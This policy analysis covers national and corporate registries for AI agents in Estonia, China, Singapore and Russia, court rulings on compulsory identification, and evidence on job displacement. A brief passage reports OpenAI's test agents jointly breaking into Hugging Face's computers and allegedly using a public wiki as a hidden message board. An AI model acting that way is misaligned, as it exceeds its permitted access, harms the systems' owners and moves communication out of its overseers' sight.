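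On 17 June, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to give agents "AI ID codes", which would let people, companies and organisations give an agent limited powers instead of access to everything they have. An owner could let an agent only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a financial limit, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The proposal came from an advisory board that includes entrepreneurs and researchers. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* names the board's chair as Markus Villig, founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, and notes that the announcement left open who pays when an agent with an ID causes harm.

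Several lawyers disliked the idea. One wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". By September officials were saying that agents would not get personal identification codes after all, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes and responsibility will*. Anni Lehari leads Aruait, a €1 million state project on AI in public services that runs until the end of 2028. She described the June announcement as a communications tactic, and said the important thing is to be able to link an agent to the person it acts for, who would remain responsible for what it does. Meelis Kull, a professor of AI at the University of Tartu, thought the codes sensible for the same reason, but added that people must be able to revoke an agent's authority.

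The draft law that followed in the autumn was narrower than the June plan. Only private individuals could register, each entering a code for one agent in a central database where others could check which agent acts for whom. The government had dropped, for the time being, its plans to admit companies and to let people register several agents. Registration would be voluntary, and no service would have to ask for a code.

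A rule of one agent per person would do little to limit how many agents run. Economy minister Liina Vahtras describes the code as an additional code for the person, used to separate what people do themselves from what a machine does for them. If the plumber's tax agent started three helper agents, all four could probably use the same code. The plumber could also run a hundred agents without a code.

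The draft would also register the wrong holders for enforcing a cap on agents. Firms are the main worry in the argument about jobs, but the register would list a plumber and leave out an accountancy firm with a thousand bookkeeping agents. To enforce a cap, Estonia would have to let companies register, make registration compulsory and count running copies.

### What an entry would prove

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent the ministry 11 pages of criticism and called the draft dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a way to prove its identity that is as strong as an ID card. If people handed all their powers to an agent with weaker protection, the whole system would become less secure. South Korea's real-name rule had a similar weakness because commenters could enter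 someone else's identity number.

The data protection regulator asked what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. An entry might show that a plumber registered a code in March, but on its own it would not show that her agent filed a particular tax return in May or that she had asked it to.

Stronger authentication would fix much of this but also make the records more revealing. Suppose the plumber's agent signs every action with a key that nobody else holds. The tax office can then be fairly sure that her agent filed the return, which protects her from impostors. But anyone who obtains the logs of several services can be just as sure which of them her agent used. Cybernetica's objection is a good one, but meeting it would make it more important to decide who can read the logs.

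Other critics worried about liability and haste. The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications said the bill should not go ahead as drafted, though its president, Ats Albre, thought the government was moving in the right direction. He wanted the law to make clear that the person stays responsible. The Competition Authority and legal experts also criticised the draft. No ministry approved it by the deadline; only the Government Office did. Vahtras replied that the law had to come first so that it would not delay the technology later. She said the state can drop the plan if agents can't be given their own means of authentication at a reasonable cost.

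*Kratt Nation*, a paper by an Estonian working group, suggests relying less on an agent's identity and putting limits in the systems that receive its actions. For example, the tax office's software might stop any agent from changing the account that receives a refund, even if the agent's code allows it. A central register would then need to hold less information about each agent's powers. But Estonia has about 800 direct public services, and Lehari says the state has no overview of how AI could operate in them and no secure way to allow it.

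Vahtras had hoped to get the bill to parliament by early November. The cabinet approved it on 12 November as an amendment to the Public Information Act, according to Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*. Its stated aims are to distinguish a person's own actions from an agent's and to tie the agent's actions to a specific person, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). No parliamentary vote has been reported since. ERR's *Valitsus liigub andmejälgija kohustuslikuks muutmisega edasi* reports that the cabinet has also approved a different amendment to the same act, on a tracker that shows people when officials look at their data.

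### China's standards and first codes

China has a broader ambition but has so far pursued it through guidance. On 26 June 2026, its market regulator released GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven national standards on how agents connect to each other. The aim is a unified identity management framework for all AI agents, according to a state television report cited in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026).

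The standards cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, and how agents find each other, cooperate and use tools. Lin and Zhang report for the Chinese news site ECNS that more than 2,000 identity codes were issued to agents in key industries at a conference in Beijing. Each code gives an agent a unique, traceable identity. China plans to promote the standards abroad, with versions in English, Russian and Arabic.

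The prefix GB/Z marks the standards as guidance, since China's compulsory national standards use GB alone. The standards therefore don't by themselves require anyone to register an agent. They could become hard to avoid if regulators or large state-owned customers began to insist on them. A government that wants most agents registered can achieve much of that through its own purchasing, without passing a law.

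If a million agents were running in China, 2,000 codes would cover only 0.2% of them, assuming one code per running agent. But one code may cover many copies. If a bank receives one code for its customer-service agent and runs 10,000 copies of it, the register shows one agent. Coverage would then be high or negligible depending on whether each code counts for all the copies running under it or for only one.

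The national plan for 2026–2030 goes further and calls for standards on agent identifiers. The government also intends to write specific rules for agents and broader AI legislation. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reports that the plan doesn't yet specify how an agent proves its identity or its authority to act for someone. The plan aims to raise the adoption of AI agents and new intelligent devices from 40% in 2025 to over 90% by 2030, but it doesn't explain how to calculate that figure. The target covers how many people or firms use the technology, not how many agents are registered.

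The surveillance risk would depend largely on whether China links the agent codes to its national online identity service, which people can use to prove to websites who they are. The plan calls for wider use of that service, but Biometric Update treats this as a separate initiative from the agent identifiers. If the government did link them, a registrar could trace an agent's code to a verified person and follow that person's delegated activity across banks, clinics and shops, provided those services recorded the code. There is no evidence that anyone has built the link.

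### Singapore and Russia

Singapore is exploring whether existing internet infrastructure can provide most of what an agent registry needs. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority is working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google on using the domain name system to identify agents. Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents* reports that in October the four companies demonstrated a way to verify agents during transactions across independent platforms.

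The domain name system turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. Whoever controls a name can also publish short records under it, which email providers already use to detect forged senders. A bank could use such records to identify its agents by publishing one half of a cryptographic key pair under its domain and having its agents sign messages with the other, secret half. A shop that receives an order could check the signature against the published key and learn that the agent belongs to the bank.

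With this kind of scheme, the shop wouldn't need to know which customer the agent was working for. The companies that answer domain-name queries could see that someone had looked up the bank's record, but thousands of customers might share that record. But if the plumber's agent had its own domain, each lookup would point to her. So the design could protect customers of large companies better than people who run their own agents.

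The bank could revoke one key and leave its other agents running. A higher authority could suspend the bank's whole domain, but that would cut off every agent that relied on the domain, along with the bank's website and email. The registry also would not count running copies of an agent, which can all sign with the same key.

Tin Pei Ling, a member of parliament, wants Singapore to go further by creating a national registry modelled on Singpass, the country's digital identity system. The registry could link each agent to an accountable organisation and to the activities that organisation had authorised. The government is considering a registry but has made nothing compulsory. Jasmin Lau, a minister, said the government would work with industry and "step in with common standards or infrastructure" where companies leave gaps. A registry that listed authorised activities would reveal more than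 the domain-name approach, but it would still contain little about private individuals if organisations were the only accountable parties it named.

Russia is at an earlier stage. A draft national strategy on digital platforms would have the government set rules for identifying an agent, its operator and the person it acts for, according to Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами*. Officials would first test the rules under an experimental legal regime. Yandex, which sells goods online and develops AI models, is helping to draft the strategy. The newspaper Vedomosti expects Yandex and the bank Sber to gain most from it.

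### Lists that companies keep

Private lists mostly identify the companies that operate agents. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, introduced a category of "signed agents" in August 2025. An agent's operator publishes a key, and the agent signs its requests to websites. Cloudflare checks the signatures, and each website decides whether to let the agent in. A signature can show that a request came from a particular company's agent without showing who the agent is acting for.

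Visa announced a related protocol for shopping in October 2025. It also lets an agent pass on details that help a shop recognise the customer and take payment. The same year, Amazon's cloud business began letting agents that browse from its machines sign their requests. Other tools, such as World's proof-of-human toolkit, aim to show that an agent is acting for a real person. Some developers put their registries on public ledgers.

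A list of operators and keys reveals very little about any user, but the traffic that passes through the company that keeps the list can reveal far more. A network company may see that a signed agent visited a cancer clinic's website, while the agent's operator knows which customer sent it there. Neither company needs the other's records for its ordinary work, but a court or a government could obtain both sets and combine them.

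If a network company removes an operator from its list, every customer of that operator may find that websites turn their agents away.

AI developers have begun to keep registers that list people instead of agents. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing give only selected users access to powerful capabilities. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that both programmes use identity checks, monitoring and revocation. Each company sets its own criteria for whom to trust and when to suspend access. There are good reasons to check who is using a model that can break into computers, but few of them apply to an agent that sorts receipts.

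### The schemes side by side

The Estonian column below describes the draft of late October, which the minister said she would revise further.

| | Estonia's bill | China's standards | Singapore's plans | Signed-agent lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Nobody; individuals may | Nobody, under the standards alone | Nobody so far | Nobody; operators apply if they want websites to recognise their agents |
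| Limit on numbers | One agent per person | None reported | None reported | No limit on running copies |
| What the registrar stores | A code and the person it belongs to | An identity code for each agent; the standards also cover descriptions of its abilities | Under the proposed registry, the responsible organisation and permitted activities | The operator and its keys |
| Who can query it | Public and private services, on terms still to be settled | Not reported | Anyone, if keys sit in ordinary domain records; unsettled for a registry | The company that keeps the list, on behalf of websites or shops |
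| Who can revoke an entry | Not settled | Not reported | The domain's owner could withdraw a key; unsettled for a registry | The company that keeps the list |
| Coverage | None yet | Just over 2,000 codes; share of all agents unknown | None yet | Unknown; only operators that take part |

The unsettled answers in the table concern querying and revoking, the powers that matter most to the tenants in the rent strike. Governments have described in some detail what their codes are for, but they have been much vaguer about who may look up a holder, whether the registrar logs each check, and how someone could challenge a suspension.

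### Eighteen days without two models

A government can stop AI agents without a registry. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Biometric Update reports that they stayed off for 18 days and that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could have it reviewed.

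Any agent that ran on either model would have stopped working unless its owner could move it to another one. One order to one company therefore affected many agents without anyone looking up their owners. This is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a state can control access to AI through a private supplier. It also weakens the claim that a registry would create this power, because the government already had it.

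The missing nationality data made the order affect more people than intended. Suppose a model has 10 million users, of whom 4 million are foreign. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities has to shut out all 10 million to exclude the foreign ones. The other 6 million would have kept their access if the company had recorded nationality.

The same record would make it easier to exclude the other 4 million again. A shutdown that affects everyone costs the company money and annoys voters, so both have a reason to press the government to end it. If only foreigners lose access, there is less pressure, and officials may issue such orders more readily. It is unclear whether such pressure shortened the shutdown in June.

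Users who lost Fable 5 under the order to Anthropic, including foreign users, could switch to another company's model. Switching would not help a person whose registration in an agent registry had been revoked, because checkpoints would refuse her agent whichever model it used. A revocation could also apply to one person or to 240 households, without a general shutdown.

### The incidents behind the demand for registers

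Much of the urgency about agent identity comes from agents that acted without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR, an organisation that studies AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had worked together and 700 had taken part in the attack, according to ERR News. The Nightingale Collective, a research group, claimed that OpenAI's agents had used a German programmers' wiki as a message board from May, making 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it couldn't respond in substance because it had not seen the group's findings.

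The schemes described here would have done little about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so no customer had any to register. A website can ask visiting agents for their codes, but an agent that breaks in through a security flaw bypasses that check, and a wiki that anyone can edit has no such check. Registers might still have shortened an investigation if the agents' requests had carried signatures traceable to OpenAI.

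Investigators would often want more than a name. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) recommends tracing agents across systems and over time, with records of each agent's origin, its permissions and the circumstances in which it acted. This would help investigators work out how authority passed from one agent to another. The paper also recommends making permission depend on an agent's observed behaviour, so that others can withdraw it when the agent becomes risky. Both ideas make sense for agents that control power stations or large sums of money. Applying them to every household's agents would require someone to keep watching what those agents do and to record far more than any register in the table would store.

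### How much these schemes can tell us

None of the registers is close to comprehensive. Estonia has no register in operation, Singapore has a demonstration, and China's codes cover a few thousand agents at most. The companies' lists leave out operators that haven't joined and people who run agents on their own machines. So nobody has observed what happens when a registrar can see nearly all agents, or when people need a registered agent to get anything done.

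A first year without misuse would be weak evidence that a registry is safe. If China issued exactly 2,000 codes and nobody misused any of them for a year, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 3 in 2,000 a year by a common rule of thumb, or 1,500 cases per million entries. That estimate also assumes that cases are independent, but one order from a minister could affect every entry on the same day.

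The schemes suggest that all three states want to know who is responsible for an agent, and none has announced a limit on the total number of agents. Registers do not always expand, however. Estonia cut back its plan within five months under criticism from lawyers, companies and its own regulators, although Vahtras says the government will decide how to proceed once it has seen how one agent per person works.

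Common standards could later make these small registers easier to link. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for humans and agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The group's work feeds into the union's main committee on security standards, whose projects on agents grew from eight to 25 in a year. These projects cover identity, permissions, monitoring of behaviour, records that others can audit, and ways to suspend an agent. A standard can specify how a suspension works, but each government will decide who may order one and on what grounds.

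## What courts have demanded of compulsory identification

Courts can overrule a government that gives itself too much power to look up or suspend people's agents. No country has a compulsory registry of AI agents in force, and no court appears to have ruled on one. But judges have ruled on registers of company owners and charity donors, permits for door-to-door speech, and identifiers for drones and internet connections. They upheld some and struck down others, and their reasons give a rough idea of which agent registries courts would uphold.

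### Who may read the register

A 2018 EU directive against money laundering required member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. WM, who owned a property company, and a company called Sovim each asked Luxembourg's registrar to hide their ownership details from the public. The registrar refused, and the disputes led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022).

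The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the public's right of access. According to its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the court accepted that fighting money laundering is a serious aim and that openness can help. But it was concerned that an unlimited number of strangers could learn about an owner's finances, keep the information and pass it on. The previous rules already let the authorities, certain businesses and anyone with a legitimate interest see the entries, and the court did not think the benefit of admitting everyone else justified the extra intrusion. The European Commission had argued that a "legitimate interest" is hard to define, but the court said this was no reason to admit the whole public.

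The ruling left the register itself in place, so owners still have to enter their names and the authorities can still read them. The judges also relied on the risk of abuse, without requiring proof that people searching the register had harmed many owners. A public list showing how many agents each person runs would probably fail for the same reasons. In 2021 the Court of Justice had similarly rejected a Latvian law that made drivers' penalty points public, because nobody had shown that publishing them was necessary for road safety.

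### Matching an identifier to a name

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) is a closer parallel to an agent registry, because it concerns the link between an identifier and a person. Organisations that represent copyright holders collect internet addresses from file-sharing networks. Hadopi, a French anti-piracy authority, then asks internet providers whose addresses they are. Hadopi warns the subscriber, sends a sterner warning if the sharing continues, and can eventually refer the case to prosecutors. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* reports that four associations challenged the scheme, which had no independent review before Hadopi obtained a name.

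All 27 judges heard the case, and they allowed the matching on condition that providers store different kinds of records separately: customers' names, the internet addresses they used, their locations, and other traffic data, which can include whom they contacted. The separation must be "genuinely watertight", so that nobody can combine the records to build a profile. An authority that asks who had a certain address at 9:02 should get only a name. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* compares such a system to a black box. A public authority other than the one requesting names must regularly check that the separation works. Hadopi's officials may not follow people from site to site, or use the addresses for anything except identifying suspects and acting against them.

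With the records separated like this, the judges thought a name alone usually revealed too little to require a court's approval for each request. With repeat offenders, however, officials who connect a name to the titles of several files may learn a good deal about that person's private life. A court or independent body must therefore approve that step first, and a human must take part in the decision. An independent body must also regularly audit Hadopi's own system.

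An agent registry could keep holders' names, agents' identifiers and checkpoint logs in separate stores. The police could then ask who was behind an agent that ran a scam, but not where else that person's agents had been. This design would also rule out the search that gave the registrar its list of 240 households in the rent strike.

A cap makes the separation harder to maintain, because the registrar may have to pool checkpoint logs to catch copied credentials. Even without names, the pooled logs would come close to the profiles the judges wanted to prevent.

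La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), a statement by one of the groups that brought the case, criticizes the ruling for permitting mass, automated access without prior review by a court. EDRi doubts that internet providers' current systems meet the court's conditions. If they don't, the main reason for exempting Hadopi from that review no longer holds. Part of the case against prior review was that Hadopi asks for too many names for anyone to check each request. An agent registrar could make the same argument, so under this ruling the schemes that identify the most people might get the least supervision.

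### Records of where people go

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained seven days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, but left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

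The US Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and police had no suspect. They got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to find the phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first handed over data on 19 users without their names. The police chose nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including those beyond the 150-metre radius. They then chose three to identify, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

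Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining even two hours of location records is a search. The majority also rejected the argument that people lose their privacy by letting a company hold their data. That argument rests on still-valid 1970s rulings about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The majority said that location records reveal far more, and that people don't really choose to share them, since ordinary phone use creates them.

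*Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026) reports that Chatrie's lawyers warned the government could draw a geofence around a church, a political rally or a gun shop to learn who was there. The registrar in the rent strike did much the same thing with agents.

Like phone location records, checkpoint logs can reveal contact with a clinic or a lawyer, and people who depend on agents can hardly avoid creating them. But the logs also resemble a list of dialled numbers, so American courts could rule either way on whether they are private. The lawyer William Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google search records. That ruling came before *Chatrie*, and another court might now decide differently.

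Both Supreme Court cases also involved police who demanded records from a company. If the state ran the registry, an official might be able to read the records without demanding them from anyone, and it is unclear whether a court would call that a search.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor thought at least the last two steps were unlawful, because the police chose whose movements to examine and whose names to obtain without going back to a judge. The police first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine users they settled on had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. A state registrar might be less willing than Google to challenge a police request.

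### Drones that broadcast an identifier

In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld a rule that requires most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position and their operator's position during flight. Anyone nearby with the right equipment can pick up the signal. The FAA keeps the names that go with the identifiers and can share them with police, but not with the public.

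The challengers called this warrantless surveillance. The judges disagreed because people fly drones in the open air, where others can see them, and the broadcast lasts only as long as the flight. They were judging the rule in general, so a pilot could still bring a challenge if police used the signals to compile a long record of where he had been.

A registry could work similarly, with checkpoints receiving only an agent's number while the registrar keeps the names. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that posts on public forums, but much weaker for one that reads its owner's medical letters, because the public could not have observed that activity.

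The regulator had also dropped a proposal to send flight data over the internet to companies that would store it for six months. A registry with central checkpoint logs would be more like that proposal than the rule the judges upheld.

### Permits to speak and lists of supporters

The village of Stratton, Ohio, required people to register with the mayor's office before going door to door to promote a cause. Permits were free, and the village treated them as a formality. Jehovah's Witnesses objected, and in *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002) the Supreme Court struck the rule down by eight votes to one. The rule covered religious and political conversations between neighbours, and it stopped people from speaking anonymously or spontaneously. The village said it wanted to prevent fraud and burglary, but the justices doubted that requiring a permit would deter burglars. They suggested that a rule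 limited to selling and fundraising might have survived.

So requiring people to register an agent before it can speak for them could break American law even if the registrar never turns anyone away. If the tenants' association had to register its agent before the agent could write to neighbours about the heating, it would be in much the same position as the Witnesses. The government could reply, though, that the association's members could still write the letters themselves. A rule that covered only agents making payments would be easier to defend, but it could not support a cap on all agents.

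In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities raising money there to give the state's attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors. The filings were supposed to be confidential, but the state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them on its website. Investigators had hardly ever used the lists to detect fraud, and they could have asked a particular charity for its list once they suspected something. The Court held, six to three, that California could not collect every charity's list for convenience when the fear of exposure might deter donors.

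The dissenters objected that most donors had shown no sign of such fear. Evidence that people change their behaviour when they know they are recorded is mixed, but the majority didn't require proof that donors in general had been deterred.

A registrar enforcing a cap on agents would have a better case than California did, because a cap depends on having everyone's entry and waiting for suspicion would make little sense. But the government would then have to justify the cap itself. The court that asked Latvia whether publishing penalty points was necessary for safer roads could well ask whether limiting agents was necessary to protect jobs.

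### Three possible registries

These courts work under different laws but apply similar tests. A government needs a specific purpose for a register and good reason to think the register serves it. It should collect only the data that purpose requires and give access only to people who have a reason to consult it. The more the records reveal, the stronger the case for having someone independent approve a search beforehand instead of auditing the system later. South Korea's constitutional court used similar reasoning when it struck down the real-name rule.

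The table applies these questions to three hypothetical registries of private individuals' agents. The last two rows are predictions, and the American predictions are less certain.

| | Public list of names | Sealed list of names | List of numbers, opened by warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see that the plumber runs four agents | Anyone | The registrar and authorised officials | The registrar sees only a number; police can get her name from a separate keeper with a warrant |
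| Whether a cap needs it | No | Perhaps, to stop people from enrolling twice | It may be enough, if nobody can get two numbers |
| Main legal weakness | It publishes more than enforcement requires | Officials may search it without asking anyone | Police may choose whom to identify |
| Likely result in the EU | Fails | Survives if activity logs stay separate and an outsider audits the system | Survives on similar conditions |
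| Likely result in the US | Uncertain, and weakest where it exposes political activity | Probably survives if it holds only names and numbers of agents | Probably survives if a judge approves each name |

A public list limited to companies and their agents would be more likely to survive a court challenge than the one in the first column, because it would reveal little about anyone's private life.

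The warrant in the last column protects people only if judges have time to read the applications. If police asked for 5,000 names a day and a judge spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would occupy about 104 judges for eight hours a day. A government would be tempted to let officials approve routine requests themselves, which would turn the third registry into something like the second.

Under all three registries, the registrar could still suspend the tenants' 246 agents, since suspension doesn't require a name. Most of these rulings concern what officials may learn about people, so they offer little help with suspension, but American case law on licences is relevant. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a state generally has to offer a hearing before it suspends a driving licence, except in an emergency. A registrar could call almost any suspicious agent an emergency,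 and a court would then have to decide how long a suspension may last before the hearing.

### When a ruling comes too late

Constitutional rights mainly restrain governments, so an American company that ran its own registry could probably remove a customer without breaching any of the American rulings described here. In countries where ministers can ignore judges, even a strong ruling would have little effect.

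Courts are also slow. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* seven years after the robbery, while the tenants in the rent strike had 14 days to answer their eviction notices. Winning may not help the person who brought the challenge. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant violated the Constitution, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Justice Alito, dissenting, wrote that the Court's ruling would make no difference to the outcome.

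By then Google had made this kind of search much harder. Since July 2025 it has stored location history on users' own devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

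## How strong the case for a cap is: evidence on displacement

A government defending a cap in court would have to show that agents are displacing people and that limiting the number of agents would help. A well-developed theory describes how displacement could harm people far beyond the loss of their wages. The 2026 employment data show a problem for one group of workers but do not establish its cause.

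### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. People steer institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs staff. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to keep people content.

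Suppose a city gets most of its revenue from taxing wages. Agents then replace half its workers, and the city makes up the lost revenue by taxing the companies that run the agents. The city would now lose more if one AI company left than if 10,000 residents did. The council is still elected, but it has a new reason to put the company's interests ahead of residents'.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can pay for lobbying, and AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch may make further replacement seem natural. Laws that protect human jobs then become harder to pass.

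States that depend on oil income offer a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments with oil income lose their incentive to look after citizens, and that AI income could have the same effect. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends heavily to keep citizens comfortable but gives them little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's source of income doesn't alone determine how much power its citizens have.

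### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, disputes the economic part of the theory. If human labour became worthless, income would go to the people who own companies, machines and land, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AIs earned wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, or governments could tax the wages heavily. The notes conclude that a few people might gain enormous power, but that humanity as a whole probably wouldn't lose it. They include a guess that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what people intend, is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

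This would do little for the plumber, who owns a van and a small pension. Her savings also depend on the state enforcing her property rights. If she lost her savings today, she could go back to work, but in the world the theory describes, nobody would need her labor. So if the objection is right, different people end up with the power than the theory predicts, but most people still lose theirs.

The risk of concentrated power also weakens the case for a cap. If the main danger is that a few people end up controlling everyone else, a registry that lets a few officials suspend everyone's agents could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

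Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include the feedback that worsens displacement but omit the resistance that displacement provokes. He cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 for rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps absorbing job losses better because of its stronger social protections. His historical examples give only modest support. He grants that machine-breaking often had short-lived effects, and the writers had leverage because studios still needed them. Under the theory, people would lose that leverage.

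Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks when humans were ever in control. Perhaps nobody controls a whole economy, but tenants have some influence over a landlord who needs them. The theory requires only that this kind of influence shrink.

*How to Count AIs* answers the worry by pointing to redistribution, perhaps focused on people who lose their jobs to automation, and to the fact that humans would keep the vote. This assumes that votes still influence governments once the state no longer depends on voters' work. The answer is better for the next few years, while governments still depend on that work, than for the distant future the theory describes.

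### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, using ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation. The ratings were produced with the language model GPT-4.

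The sample shows no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put young people's employment in exposed jobs 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. This gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

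The 19% combines a fall in employment with growth that didn't happen. For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were about 890 in June 2026. Had their numbers grown like those of their peers, there would have been 1,100. Of the 210 missing jobs, 110 existed in 2022 and 100 would have come from growth.

People who switch occupations can also widen the gap. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs. If 100 programmers become electricians, the groups number 900 and 1,100, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. Switching can't explain the whole gap in the ADP sample, because total employment fell by about 2% among 22- to 25-year-olds while it grew by 11% among people aged 35 to 40. But the share of young people who lost out is probably far smaller than 19%.

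### Whether AI caused the gap

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the research came out in 2025. High rates discourage hiring, and they may have hit the occupations that happen to be exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after adjusting for exposure to interest rates and for remote work, and after excluding technology firms. They add that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

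The pattern across jobs is better evidence that AI played a part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do to separate occupations where AI mostly does a task from those where it mostly helps someone do it. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where AI does the task, while employment was flat or rising where it helps, especially for experienced workers. Interest rates alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

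Other results point away from AI. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for education, though education may be part of how AI has its effect, because models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach. Some of the trends diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. A summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. The researchers present all these results as descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

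SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. This makes the result less likely to be peculiar to ADP's customers. But ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, so if hiring fell much earlier that year, something else must have started the decline.

Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, describes this kind of work as correlating employment trends with an occupation's exposure to AI. Exposure is a property of the occupation, so it doesn't show whether a particular employer used AI. Researchers could compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but firms may adopt it because they are already growing or in trouble.

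Even if AI caused the whole gap, agents may not be the cause. Someone with an ordinary chatbot can do work that a junior colleague used to do, and a cap on agents wouldn't restrict chatbots. A general cap would also take agents away from workers in occupations where AI seems to help them. The data therefore support a policy aimed at entry-level hiring in certain occupations more than a cap on everyone's agents.

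### More traffic from agents

Another kind of evidence is crowding on the internet. In AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July report by the network company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700%.

An increase of 1,700% means 18 times as many requests, but without the starting level we can infer little about agents' share of traffic. If agents had made one request in a thousand before and other traffic stayed the same, they would now make fewer than two in a hundred. The non-human half also includes older software, such as the programs search engines use to index websites.

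The number of web requests agents make doesn't measure job displacement either. The plumber's agent might load 50 pages to find a part she would have found in five, without putting anyone out of work. Heavy traffic can slow a website down or raise its costs, but the website can limit requests from each visitor without knowing how many agents exist.

### Tracing a culprit is a different problem

Much of the demand for agent identity is unrelated to displacement. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers so that victims can trace harm to a responsible person. Investigators eventually traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, but the next attacker might hide its identity. The article by Hadfield and colleagues draws on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. They recommend stricter checks for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising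 biological materials, but would let other businesses ignore an agent's identity. They don't propose a cap, and they warn that central registries could expose sensitive information.

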